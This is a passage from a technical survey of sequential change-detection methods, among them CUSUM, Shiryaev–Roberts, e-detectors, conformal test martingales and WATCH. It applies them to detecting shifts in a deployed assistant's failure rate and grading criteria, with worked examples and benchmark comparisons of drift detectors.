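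In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay at every average run length, not just very long ones. His result requires independent cases and known distributions before and after the change. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, point out that the distribution after a change is rarely known in practice, so the result is a benchmark for the shortest delay one can hope for.

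The worst case can also be too pessimistic. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) shows that Lorden's measure is the right one when the date of the change may depend on the data so far and the overseer doesn't know how. That could fit graders who revise their criteria in response to the answers they read. It fits less well if a company introduces new policies on the first of the month, because that date doesn't depend on recent verdicts. An overseer who knows such dates could expect to improve on CUSUM.

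Albert Shiryaev's Bayesian alternative from the 1960s uses that kind of knowledge, starting from a probability that the change will come at each case. In the simplest version, if the change has not yet happened, it comes at the next case with constant probability ρ. A false alarm carries a loss of 1, and each case of delay carries a loss of c. The monitor with the lowest expected loss updates the probability that the change has already happened and raises an alarm when this probability passes a threshold.

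If ρ shrinks towards zero, Shiryaev's rule becomes the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which no longer needs a value for ρ:

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ), starting from R₀ = 0.

A failure by the assistant multiplies 1 + Rₙ₋₁ by 1.5, and a pass multiplies it by 0.944. Before a change, R grows by 1 per case on average, so a threshold of 10,000 ensures an average run length of at least 10,000. Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the evidence for all possible dates of the change, whereas CUSUM uses only the most likely one.

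Pollak and Tartakovsky proved that the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, if restarted after every false alarm, has the shortest average delay for a change that comes in the distant future, after many false alarms. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) treats this as a separate branch of the theory. This case resembles a system that runs for years under the same monitor. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a direct comparison in which CUSUM was faster for early changes and Shiryaev–Roberts for late ones. The two procedures' delays have the same leading term, ln(γ)/D, so the choice between them usually matters less than the size of D.

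### The delay for the assistant

If the average run length is 10,000 labelled cases, its natural logarithm is 9.21. A rise in the failure rate from 10% to 15% has a divergence of 0.0122, so it should take about 9.21/0.0122, or 750, labelled cases to detect. A rise from 10% to 30% has a divergence of 0.154 and should take about 60.

This rule is accurate only for very long run lengths, and it overestimates the delay for small changes. A CUSUM with a threshold of 9.21 has an average run length of at least 10,000, but for the rise to 15% the true average is about 1.1 million. It is this high because tests that start at neighbouring cases share nearly all their data, so their false alarms come in clusters with long gaps between them. Lowering the threshold to about 4.6 brings the average run length down to 10,000 and the delay to about 310 cases. The table's last column gives such estimates,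 based on standard approximations, for a CUSUM designed for the change in each row.

| Failure rate rises from 10% to | Divergence per case | Delay by the rule | Delay with the threshold set for a run length of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.0021 | 4,380 | 1,060 |
| 15% | 0.0122 | 750 | 310 |
| 20% | 0.0444 | 210 | 110 |
| 30% | 0.154 | 60 | 40 |

The rule is still useful for planning because it errs on the safe side here and shows that the delay depends mostly on the size of the change. The run length matters much less because the delay grows only with its logarithm. Under the rule, raising the run length from 10,000 to 100,000 lengthens the delay by only a quarter.

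Individual detection delays can differ widely from the average. Xie and colleagues simulated a shift of 0.1 standard deviations at sample 500, too small to see in a plot of the data. A CUSUM chart with a threshold of 2 detected the shift 60 samples later, although the average delay for such a chart is about 250 samples. With a threshold of 1, the chart raised a false alarm at sample 112.

The rule counts labelled cases. If graders label 5% of the assistant's answers, it takes 15,000 answers to reach 750 labelled cases, and those answers include about 750 more failures than the same number did before the change. Even the better figure of 310 labelled cases takes about 6,200 answers.

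Many overseers track more than one measure. Suppose the company tracks 50 and still wants only one false alarm per 10,000 labelled cases overall. False alarm rates add up, so each measure needs an average run length of 500,000 cases. By the rule, the delay becomes ln(500,000)/0.0122, or about 1,070 cases instead of 750. This increase is modest if every case counts towards every measure. But if the measures are the failure rates of 50 equally common types of request and only one of them changes, the monitor needs 1,070 labelled cases of that type, which means labelling more than 50,000 in all.

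### What makes the delay longer

Late labels add directly to the detection delay. If graders work two weeks behind an assistant that answers 1,000 requests a day, the alarm comes 14,000 answers later than it otherwise would, no matter how good the chart is.

A gradual change produces little evidence at first. A CUSUM designed for a rise from 10% to 15% drifts upwards only once the failure rate passes about 12.4%. If the rate climbs steadily from 10% to 15% over 2,000 labelled cases, the chart tends to fall for the first 940 or so. But it then adds up the small amounts of evidence from later cases, and *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) gives detecting gradual shifts as the chart's main use.

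The overseer seldom knows how large the change will be, and a chart designed for the wrong size takes longer to detect it. The extra delay is greater when the chart is designed for too large a change. With average run lengths of 10,000, a chart designed for a rise to 30% would take about 570 cases to detect a rise to 15%, compared with 310 for one designed for 15%. A chart designed for 15% would take about 55 cases to detect a rise to 30%, compared with 40 for one designed for 30%. Designing for the smallest change that matters is therefore safer.

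A generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test avoids the choice. After each case, it compares every possible combination of starting date and new failure rate and keeps the one that fits best. For example, if 51 of the last 300 verdicts are failures, the best-fitting rate for that stretch is 17%, and the evidence for a change 300 cases ago is 300 times the divergence between 17% and 10%, or 6.9. If 10 of the last 40 are failures, the evidence for a change 40 cases ago is only 3.7. The test uses the larger number, and when it raises an alarm, it also estimates when the change happened and how big it was.

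Lorden showed that this test also achieves a delay of about ln(γ)/D in the limit, where D is now the divergence for whatever change occurs. At ordinary run lengths it is slower than a CUSUM designed for the right change, because testing so many combinations raises the risk of a false alarm and so requires a higher threshold. It also needs more computation. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe a simpler method by Lorden and Moshe Pollak that estimates the new rate from earlier cases and applies the estimate to the next one.

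An estimated baseline causes false alarms as well as delay. If the reference period has 1,000 verdicts and the true failure rate is 11%, the overseer has roughly a one in six chance of seeing 10% or less. A CUSUM built on a baseline of 10% would then have an average run length of about 3,000 instead of 10,000, or about 1,200 if the true rate were 12%. These extra alarms would come from the error in the baseline, not from a change in the failure rate.

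One way to correct for error in the baseline is to widen the chart's limits. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* applies a method by Axel Gandy and Jan Terje Kvaløy that resamples the reference data to estimate how far off the baseline could be. With 100 reference measurements, the method widens the limits of an EWMA chart from 2.94 to 3.38 times the chart's standard deviation. This gives a 90% chance that the average run length is at least the intended 465. Gandy and Kvaløy found that the correction delayed detection only slightly.

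A short reference period does more harm the longer monitoring continues. Kirch and Stoehr (2020), in *Asymptotic delay times of sequential tests based on U-statistics*, studied monitors that compare the sum of new measurements with the sum expected from the reference mean. Any error in that mean is added again with each new case, so the accumulated error grows in proportion to the number of new cases, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. The two become comparable when there are as many new cases as reference cases. Kirch and Stoehr found that the reference data have a negligible effect on the detection delay for changes well before that point but can largely determine it for changes long after. A month of reference data is therefore a weak basis for several years of monitoring, unless the overseer adds newer cases that someone has checked.

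The same monitors can give extra weight to departures soon after monitoring begins, which makes them faster at detecting early changes but slower at detecting late ones. Ghezzi, Rossi and Trapani (2024), in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection*, run several weightings at once and raise an alarm if any of them crosses its limit. They set the limits to control the overall false alarm rate. In their simulations, this method detected both early and late changes with short delays.

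Each verdict provides less information when verdicts are correlated. Suppose graders mark answers in batches of 20, and a grader's mood makes verdicts within a batch correlate at 0.1. The variance of the number of failures in a batch is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large as for independent verdicts, so about 2,900 verdicts give as precise a failure rate as 1,000 independent ones. A chart that ignores this raises too many false alarms, and a corrected chart needs nearly three times as many cases to detect a change.

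*Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of work by the statistician Tze Leung Lai, describes how he extended Lorden's theory to dependent data in 1998. In his version, each step of the CUSUM compares how probable the new case is with and without a change, given all the earlier cases. If the average step after the change settles at a positive value I, the best possible delay is about ln(γ)/I. The simple recursion usually fails for such data, so Lai limited the calculation to a sliding window of recent cases. The overseer still needs a model of the dependence, such as how strongly verdicts from one grader tend to agree.

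### When the alarm must also name the change

Recording the type of each request helps to separate the two explanations for a rise to 15%, more hard requests or a tighter criterion. There are then four possible results per case, and the two explanations predict different proportions:

| | Routine, pass | Routine, fail | Hard, pass | Hard, fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 76% | 4% | 14% | 6% |
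| More hard requests | 57% | 3% | 28% | 12% |
| Tighter criterion | 72% | 8% | 13% | 7% |

The extra column in the log also makes detection faster. With the overall failure rate alone, the divergence from the old proportions is 0.0122, and the rule gives a delay of 750 cases. With the extra column, the divergence is 0.105 for the change in case mix, which shortens the delay to about 90 cases, and 0.018 for the tighter criterion, which shortens it to about 520.

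In 1995 Igor Nikiforov extended Lorden's approach to monitors that must choose among several listed explanations, and Lai later adapted it to dependent data. *Change, dependence, and discovery* describes Lai's monitor, which keeps a CUSUM for each explanation. It raises an alarm when the evidence favours one explanation over both "nothing has changed" and every other explanation by a set margin. The delay therefore depends on whichever alternative is hardest to rule out. If the criterion is tighter, each case gives on average 0.109 of evidence against the case-mix explanation but only 0.018 against no change at all. By the time the monitor can detect a change, it will usually have ruled out the case mix as the sole cause.

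The method can only distinguish between explanations that someone has listed and that predict different data. It cannot distinguish a tighter criterion from a decline in the assistant that produces the same four proportions, because the divergence between the two predicted distributions is zero.

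## Tests that stay valid under continuous monitoring

A CUSUM chart for verdicts works only if someone specifies the failure rates before and after the change. An overseer could skip that step and use an ordinary significance test, but the test's error rate applies to a single look at the data, not to repeated tests as new batches of verdicts arrive.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose the customer-service assistant's failure rate stays at 10%, and each day the overseer tests that day's verdicts at the 5% level. The chance of getting through n days without a false alarm is 0.95ⁿ, which is 49% after 14 days and 1% after 90.

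Pooling all the verdicts so far delays false alarms but doesn't prevent them. Let z be the number of standard errors by which the pooled failure rate exceeds 10%. By the law of the iterated logarithm, z keeps returning to values near √(2 ln ln n), where n is the number of verdicts. That expression grows without limit, so z is certain to pass any fixed threshold eventually. It grows very slowly (2.1 after 10,000 verdicts, 2.3 after a million), but chance fluctuations can cause false alarms much earlier. An overseer who runs a two-sided 5% test after each of 10 equal batches has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. With 100 batches, the chance is about 37%.

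Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tested a textbook confidence bound with a 10% error rate on simulated pass-or-fail data. The bound kept to that rate when they checked it once per sequence. But when they rechecked it as each of 1,000 sequences grew to 1,000 cases, the share of sequences with at least one error soon passed 10%.

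The overseer could divide the 5% among all the tests. If the shares are proportional to 1/i², the 100th test may use only 0.0003%. If each test instead gets half the share of the one before, the z needed for an alarm grows with the square root of the number of batches. This cancels the precision gained from the extra data, so the bounds never narrow. Both schemes are also stricter than necessary because they ignore the overlap between tests on pooled data. Econometricians faced the same problem, and in 1996 Chu, Stinchcombe and White proposed alarm limits that widen over time.

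### From Wald's test to betting

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald designed a test whose result can be checked after every case. It multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the cases seen so far. When the test compares a failure rate of 15% with one of 10%, each failure multiplies the product by 1.5 and each pass by 0.944. With error rates of 5% for false alarms and 10% for misses, the test stops and accepts 15% if the product reaches 18, or 10% if it falls to about 0.105. If the true rate is 15%, the test needs about 190 cases on average, while a test with a sample size fixed in advance needs about 360.

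Wald's product is also the wealth of a gambler who bets against "nothing has changed". If the failure rate is 10%, fair odds on a failure are 9 to 1. A bettor who always stakes one eighteenth of her money on "fail" multiplies it by 1.5 after a failure and by 0.944 after a pass, exactly as in Wald's test. Starting with $100, she might do as follows:

| Case | Stake on "fail" | Verdict | Wealth afterwards |
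|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.56 | Pass | $94.44 |
| 2 | $5.25 | Fail | $141.67 |
| 3 | $7.87 | Pass | $133.80 |
| 4 | $7.43 | Fail | $200.69 |
| 5 | $11.15 | Fail | $301.04 |

If the failure rate is still 10%, her expected wealth after the next case equals her present wealth, because 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1. This makes her wealth a test martingale. Ville's inequality, from 1939, implies that the probability she ever multiplies her money by 20 is at most 1 in 20. To see why, suppose she plans to stop as soon as she has $2,000. If she had more than a 5% chance of getting there, her expected wealth would exceed $100, which is impossible with fair bets. The overseer can therefore check the results after every case and raise an alarm at $2,000, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

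The bettor may change her stake at any time, as long as she does so before seeing the next verdict. She can therefore learn the new failure rate as she goes, without knowing it in advance. The bet also remains valid if the failure rate moves around below 10%, since she then loses money on average.

For some hypotheses, no sequence of fair bets on the full data can ever make money. Statisticians then use an e-process, a more general measure of evidence. If the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when someone decides to stop. It supports the same alarm rule, with the same limit on false alarms.

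### Two guarantees against false alarms

A test martingale limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, while a CUSUM chart will eventually raise one and limits only how often they occur, through its average run length. The test martingale's stronger guarantee makes it slower to detect a change that comes late.

If the assistant's failure rate rises to 15% on the day the betting starts, the bettor needs about 245 cases (ln(20)/0.0122) to multiply her money by 20. But she loses money while nothing has changed, since the logarithm of her wealth falls by 0.0109 per case on average. After 1,000 uneventful cases, her $100 has typically shrunk to about a fifth of a cent. She has to win that back first, so the delay grows to about 1,140 cases. The delay increases linearly with the length of the uneventful period.

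*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting a new bet at every case, as if a new bettor arrived each time with $1. The bettor who arrives just after the change has lost nothing, so she can react quickly. An e-detector adds up all the bettors' money and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, say $10,000. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the expected total is at most $1 per case so far, and the average run length is at least 10,000 cases.

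If each bettor multiplies her money by the same factor Lₙ at case n, the total follows a simple rule:

Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1).

When Lₙ is a likelihood ratio, this is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. E-detectors extend it by allowing Lₙ to be any fair bet, so the overseer does not have to know the distribution of the data. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors were the first method with a proven run length for many such problems.

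Shin and colleagues tested their detector on the points margin of every Cleveland Cavaliers basketball game from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeds 80 points and that the average before the change was at most −1. With a run length of at least 1,000 games, more than ten seasons, the detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season. The alarm showed only that the margins had improved, and connecting it to LeBron James's return to the team in 2014 required outside knowledge.

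A detector with an average run length of 10,000 can still have a high chance of an early false alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves a bound by which a threshold of 10,000 limits the chance of a false alarm within the first 500 cases to at most 500/10,000, or 5%.

The same construction can also provide the stronger guarantee if the bettors share a starting $1 instead of getting $1 each. Later bettors must then start with very little. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) shrink the shares as slowly as they can, but the bettor who starts at case 4,000 still gets only about 2.5 millionths of the dollar. At the assistant's rate of growth, that bettor needs about 1,050 cases to make up for the small start. A bettor who had staked one eighteenth of her money since the first case would need about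 3,600 to recover her losses. Liu and colleagues also prove that any monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm must take longer to detect later changes, and that the delay grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the date of the change.

For an assistant that runs for years, it usually makes more sense to control the run length (the average time until a false alarm) than the probability of ever raising one, because staff can investigate a false alarm and restart the monitor. Limiting that probability makes more sense when an alarm leads to something hard to reverse, such as withdrawing a medical device.

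### Has the failure rate risen too far?

Few companies would act on a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 10.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether a model's risk has risen by more than a tolerance. Risk here means the average loss on a chosen measure, such as the failure rate. They calculate an upper confidence bound once for the risk in the reference period. After every case or batch, they update a lower confidence bound on the risk since deployment. This lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with high probability. In the betting version, the bound excludes every failure rate against which a bettor has won enough money.

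The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

In a simulation with 1,000 reference cases, Podkopaev and Ramdas obtained an upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the observed risk. With the same margin, a baseline of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the test would raise an alarm only when the lower bound for the assistant passed 17.5%. A rise to 15% would count as acceptable. Even a bettor who knew the new rate would need about 1,800 verdicts to detect a rise to 20%, compared with about 110 for a CUSUM with a run length of 10,000. The CUSUM is faster because it treats the baseline as exact, reacts to smaller rises and allows repeated false alarms.

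The tolerance is useful when changes look worse than they are. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10 points. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently do that much harm. Moving the digits did, although a person would probably find this distortion the least troublesome. With photographs and a tolerance of 5 points, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently set off the alarm.

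The method also allows the risk to keep changing, but it then tests the average risk since monitoring began, which responds slowly to a late change. If the failure rate rises from 10% to 20% after 10,000 verdicts, the average takes another 30,000 verdicts to reach 17.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case, as Lorden did. This replaces the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm with a minimum on the average number of cases before one. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) shows that a scheme of this kind, which starts a new confidence sequence at every case, produces an e-detector.

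Like any test that monitors an average, this one can't distinguish a tighter criterion from a larger share of hard requests. Later versions need fewer verdicts or none. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) cites one of these versions, which uses a second model to estimate the errors. If that model learned from old verdicts, it will keep applying the old criterion.

### Do new cases look like old ones?

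Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced conformal test martingales in 2003. These test whether the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same cases is equally probable. If the criterion changes partway through, the cases are no longer exchangeable, because unusual verdicts are concentrated at the end.

The monitor scores each case by how badly it fits a model's prediction. For a model that predicts medical costs, the score could be the size of the model's error. The monitor then ranks each new score among the earlier ones. If 4 of 99 earlier scores are higher, the new case gets a p-value of (4 + u)/100, where u is a random number between 0 and 1. As long as the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

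A bettor who expects strange cases bets on small p-values. One simple bet multiplies her money by 1.5 − p for each p-value. If the next three p-values are 0.04, 0.30 and 0.10, her money grows by a factor of 1.46 × 1.20 × 1.40, or about 2.45. Ville's inequality again limits false alarms, and the overseer needs neither a known failure rate nor a model of the data.

In simulations where the share of one class changed, Podkopaev and Ramdas found serious weaknesses in the martingale. When the classifier's accuracy had already fallen by more than ten points at the start, the martingale detected no change, because all the cases came after the change and were therefore exchangeable. When 100 normal cases came first, it still missed the change in a large share of 50 runs. It also behaved much the same whether a slow drift was harmless or harmful. Evidence can even shrink after a change, because the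 new cases join the comparison pool and start to look normal.

A fixed reference set avoids that last problem, but if its cases are slightly unrepresentative by chance, a bettor can profit from the difference even though nothing has changed. Earlier work that Liu and colleagues build on addresses this by charging her a penalty on every bet. With 1,000 reference cases and a 95% confidence band, she makes money only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than about 0.043.

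The penalty also reduces her wealth before a change, so later changes take longer to detect. In simulations where scores rose by one standard deviation, the earlier method had a median delay of 24 cases for an immediate change and 216 for a change after 4,000 cases. Restarting the bet at every case largely removes this problem. On corrupted photographs that followed 8,000 clean ones, the method of Liu and colleagues had a median delay of 51 cases, against 245 for the earlier one. They monitored only the classifier's uncertainty about each image. An overseer would have to base the scores on verdicts to detect a changed criterion.

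Cases can also fail to be exchangeable when no one has changed anything. *The Premise Is the Problem* describes monitors of forecasting models in which the monitor's scores depend on one another because the forecast errors do, and adapting the model can make this dependence worse. Graders' verdicts would also depend on one another if a grader's mood lasted for a whole batch, and the limit on false alarms would no longer hold.

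### WATCH: adjusting for a change in inputs

A conformal martingale will eventually raise an alarm if the assistant merely receives more hard requests. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Each case's weight is how common its kind of input is now, divided by how common it was in the reference period.

Take the 1,000 reference requests from the earlier example, with 40 failures among 800 routine requests and 60 among 200 hard ones. If the share of hard requests rises from 20% to 40%, each hard case gets a weight of 0.40/0.20 = 2, and each routine case a weight of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The weighted failure rate of the reference cases becomes

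(40 × 0.75 + 60 × 2) / 1,000 = 15%,

which matches the new failure rate, so there is nothing to bet on. If the company has tightened its criterion instead, the mix of requests is the same and every weight is 1. The reference rate then stays at 10% against a new rate of 15%, and the bettor can make money.

WATCH estimates these weights with a classifier that learns to distinguish old inputs from new ones. A separate conformal martingale sees only the inputs and measures how far each lies from its nearest neighbours. When this input-only monitor passes a threshold, the main monitor starts to reweight. The two together provide a diagnosis:

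| Main monitor | Input-only monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Alarm | Mild input drift, for which reweighting is enough |
| Alarm | Alarm | Input drift too severe for reweighting |
| Alarm | Quiet | Concept shift |

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) had already used several martingales to identify the cause of a change. The method monitored the camera images and outputs of a simulated aircraft as it taxied. A worn camera should change only the images, while a new airport changes both. Over 100 trials, the method identified a worn camera after 15 image sequences on average and a new airport after 22, with no errors. But it uses no verdicts, so it would miss a new rule about what counts as good taxiing. WATCH does use outcomes, so it is more relevant to a changed objective.

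### How WATCH performed

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH with neural networks that predict a number, using three public datasets: a medical spending survey (33,005 records), hourly bike rentals (17,379), and superconducting materials (21,263). To simulate mild input drift in the medical data, they sampled more young and highly educated people after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. The network's prediction ranges remained as reliable as intended. On average, WATCH avoided the unnecessary alarms that the standard conformal martingale raised.

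The simulated concept shift altered the outcomes as a function of some of the inputs, starting 100 cases after deployment. The table gives the average detection delay over 200 runs. The first three columns of delays are for monitors with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the last two are for monitors with an average run length of 20,000.

| Data | WATCH | Standard conformal martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH, restarted | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarted |
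|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected changes no faster than the standard martingale, so the benefit of reweighting is fewer unnecessary alarms. Under the stronger guarantee, it detected them three to five times as fast as the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, probably partly because their test recorded only whether each outcome fell outside the predicted range, while WATCH ranked the size of every error. Under the weaker guarantee, the difference was large only for superconductors, but WATCH ran in less than a second, while the restarted test took between 82 and 216 seconds.

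Detection may take longer than this in a system that has run normally for a long time, because here the change came after only 100 cases, before the bettor had much time to lose money. Oda, who re-implemented WATCH, also found that it detected strong changes quickly.

In tests on corrupted images, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the standard martingale. It missed slightly more real changes when the corruption was mild and slightly fewer when it was severe.

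To test the diagnosis, Prinster and colleagues simulated mild drift, severe drift and concept shift in the medical data. In each case, the two monitors' paths, averaged over 200 runs, matched the correct row of the diagnosis table. These averages do not show how often a single run would give the wrong diagnosis, which an overseer with one system needs to know.

### A correction to the theory

Ville's inequality applies to WATCH only if the bets are fair. The first four versions of the paper stated that weighted p-values are independent of one another for any distribution of the data, if the weights are correct. The fifth version corrects this claim, after the researchers reviewed the theory with the AI model Claude Opus 5 and found a gap.

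A counterexample uses three coin flips. The first two are fair. The third copies the second if the first two differ and is fair otherwise. Each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. But when the second p-value is below 0.5, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A bettor who knows this can expect to gain 8.3% on that round even though the hypothesis is true.

The corrected theorem requires that the order of past cases does not affect the next case, once the collection of past cases is known. Independent cases meet this requirement, and WATCH's hypothesis of pure input drift assumes independence, so Prinster and colleagues consider their experiments unaffected. Verdicts from human graders might not meet it. If a grader is harsher on an answer that follows an excellent one, the order of the answers affects the verdicts.

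Another gap in WATCH, as it was run, is that its 1% limit on false alarms is approximate. Once reweighting starts, WATCH compares every new case with the same reference cases, so all the later p-values share any errors in those cases. The limit then holds exactly only if the reference scores match their true distribution perfectly, or if the overseer draws fresh reference cases for each new case. With a large reference set, the error should be small.

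### A changed objective or a changed world?

Prinster and colleagues illustrate concept shift with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A new strain of microbe appears that is especially severe in children, so patients of the same age now have a different risk. The main monitor raises an alarm and the input-only monitor does not. Here the world has changed, but the recorded outcomes could have changed in the same way, leading to the same alarm and diagnosis, if the hospital had instead adopted a definition of sepsis that included more children. WATCH can therefore narrow the cause to a change in P(Y|X), but it can't determine whether the objective or the world changed.

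Even the narrower diagnosis can be wrong. If a shop relaxes its returns policy and customers start asking more about returns, both monitors may go off. WATCH would then diagnose severe input drift, and the company might collect more examples of these requests without noticing that the old verdicts on them are out of date. Poor weights also cause errors. In one simulation, Prinster and colleagues used a classifier that was too simple to distinguish old inputs from new ones, and the main monitor raised an alarm over drift that a better classifier handled. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) notes that a rejection in a related test shows that either P(Y|X) has changed or the weights are wrong, but not which.

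According to the same work, some changes in P(Y|X) leave the distribution of scores unchanged. If a model's predictions used to be mostly too high and are now mostly too low by the same amounts, a score based on the size of the error has the same distribution as before. This can also happen when a company swaps one requirement for another, a change that McNemar's test can miss too.

An overseer could add a third bet by having graders regrade a few randomly chosen old answers from the archive each day. Suppose a bettor multiplies her money by 1.5 for each verdict that becomes stricter and by 0.5 for each that becomes more lenient, which is a fair bet if the criterion has not changed. The 28 stricter and 8 more lenient verdicts in the earlier example would multiply her money by 1.5²⁸ × 0.5⁸, or about 330, well past the threshold of 20, and the overseer could have checked after every answer.

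For sepsis, staff would apply the current definition to old patient records. A wider definition would make this archive bet profitable, but a new microbe would not, because it cannot change those records. If the main monitor raises an alarm and the input-only monitor and the archive bet do not, a change in the world or in the system becomes the more likely explanation, provided the archive bet has covered enough old cases to have had a fair chance of winning.

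## Simulations that compare drift detectors

In a simulation, the researcher introduces the change and so knows when it happened and what kind it was. The researcher can therefore count a detector's false alarms and misses, which is seldom possible with a deployed system. Most of these studies compare a few detectors that come with standard software.

### How the classic detectors decide

DDM, ADWIN and the Page–Hinkley test all read a stream of right and wrong answers from a model.

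DDM (Drift Detection Method) tracks the error rate p over all cases since it started, along with its standard error s. It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest, and raises an alarm when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by three times the stored s. This baseline can be low by chance, which makes early false alarms likely. If the true error rate is 10%, there is a 4% chance that the first 30 cases, the usual minimum, contain no errors. The stored values are then zero, and the next error sets off the alarm.

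ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, ADWIN raises an alarm and drops the older part. Otherwise, the window grows as new results arrive.

The Page–Hinkley test is closely related to CUSUM but does not need an error rate specified in advance. It subtracts the average of all results so far and a small allowance from each result, then adds up the differences. It raises an alarm when the sum has risen a set amount above its lowest value.

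Suppose the customer-service assistant has had 10,000 verdicts with a failure rate of 10%, and the rate then rises to 15%. At common settings, and ignoring random variation, ADWIN raises an alarm after about 1,000 more verdicts, Page–Hinkley after about 1,200 and DDM after about 1,400. A CUSUM designed for exactly that rise takes about 310 if its average run length is 10,000. The comparison is rough because the detectors' false alarm rates differ.

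D3 does not use verdicts. It trains a classifier to distinguish older inputs from recent ones, and raises an alarm if the classifier does this well on inputs it has not trained on. The operator picks the threshold by hand, which Cobb and Van Looveren consider unusable in practice because nobody knows how often to expect a false alarm.

### Oda's two-part monitor

Oda designed a monitor that trains two classifiers to predict whether a case is old or recent, one from the input alone and the other from the input and its outcome label. If the relationship between input and outcome hasn't changed, the label doesn't improve the prediction, no matter how much the inputs have changed.

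For example, take 1,000 of the assistant's requests from before the share of hard requests doubled and 1,000 from after. They include 200 old hard requests and 400 recent ones, so a hard request is recent with probability 2/3. Knowing the verdict doesn't change that probability, because two thirds of the failures (120 of 180) and two thirds of the passes (280 of 420) are recent. If the company tightened its criterion instead, a routine request is equally likely to be old or recent. But 80 of the 120 routine requests that failed are recent, so the verdict helps tell recent requests from old ones.

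A companion paper, *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026), defines the measure as

D = CE(Z|X) − CE(Z|X,Y),

where Z records whether a case is old or recent. CE is the cross-entropy, which is the average penalty for a classifier's wrong or unsure guesses on new cases. In theory, D is zero whenever P(Y|X) has stayed the same. The monitor reports a changed rule if D is clearly above zero, and input drift if only the input-only classifier finds a difference. If old and recent inputs barely overlap, it reports that they are not comparable.

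### Oda's benchmark

Oda compared this monitor with six others on simulated streams of 20,000 cases, where any change occurred at case 10,000. In the SEA streams, the outcome depends on whether the sum of two numbers passes a threshold, and the change moves that threshold. In the STAGGER streams, the change replaces one logical rule about an object's size, colour and shape with another. These changes resemble a changed objective because the same input gets a different outcome. Other streams contained only input drift or no change. Oda ran ten random seeds for each of the four kinds of stream.

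| Detector | False alarms | Missed changes | Correct type | Delay, in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% of SEA changes | 50% | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 50% | 21–660 |
| EDDM, a variant of DDM | 100% | – | – | – |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 50% | 90–690 |
| D3 | 0% | All SEA and STAGGER changes | 50% | 1,000 |
| WATCH, re-implemented | 20% | 60% of SEA changes | 100% | 34–5,506 |
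| Two-part monitor | 0% | 0% | 100% | 500–1,650 |

Only WATCH and the two-part monitor report the type of change. For the others, Oda scored the action that an alarm implies, which is retraining for the error-based detectors and reweighting the old data for D3. An error-based detector that reacts to every change must score 50%, since retraining is the right response to changed rules but not to input drift. D3 also scored 50%, which is odd because it detected only input drift, the type of change Oda assigned to its alarms.

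The error-based detectors raised alarms when only the inputs had drifted, so an operator who retrained after each alarm would have retrained when the rule had not changed. D3 raised no false alarms but missed every rule change, as expected of a detector that uses only inputs.

The two-part monitor made no errors in 40 runs, so its true error rate could still be as high as about 9%. Each kind of stream had only ten runs, so the upper bound for any single kind is about 31%.

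A poor default threshold can make a good detector look bad, so Oda also tried to find a threshold for each detector that produced no false alarms on separate streams without a change. DDM and EDDM raised false alarms at every setting he tried. Page–Hinkley stopped raising them only at a threshold so high that it missed every SEA change. ADWIN missed 60% of the SEA changes at its threshold for no false alarms.

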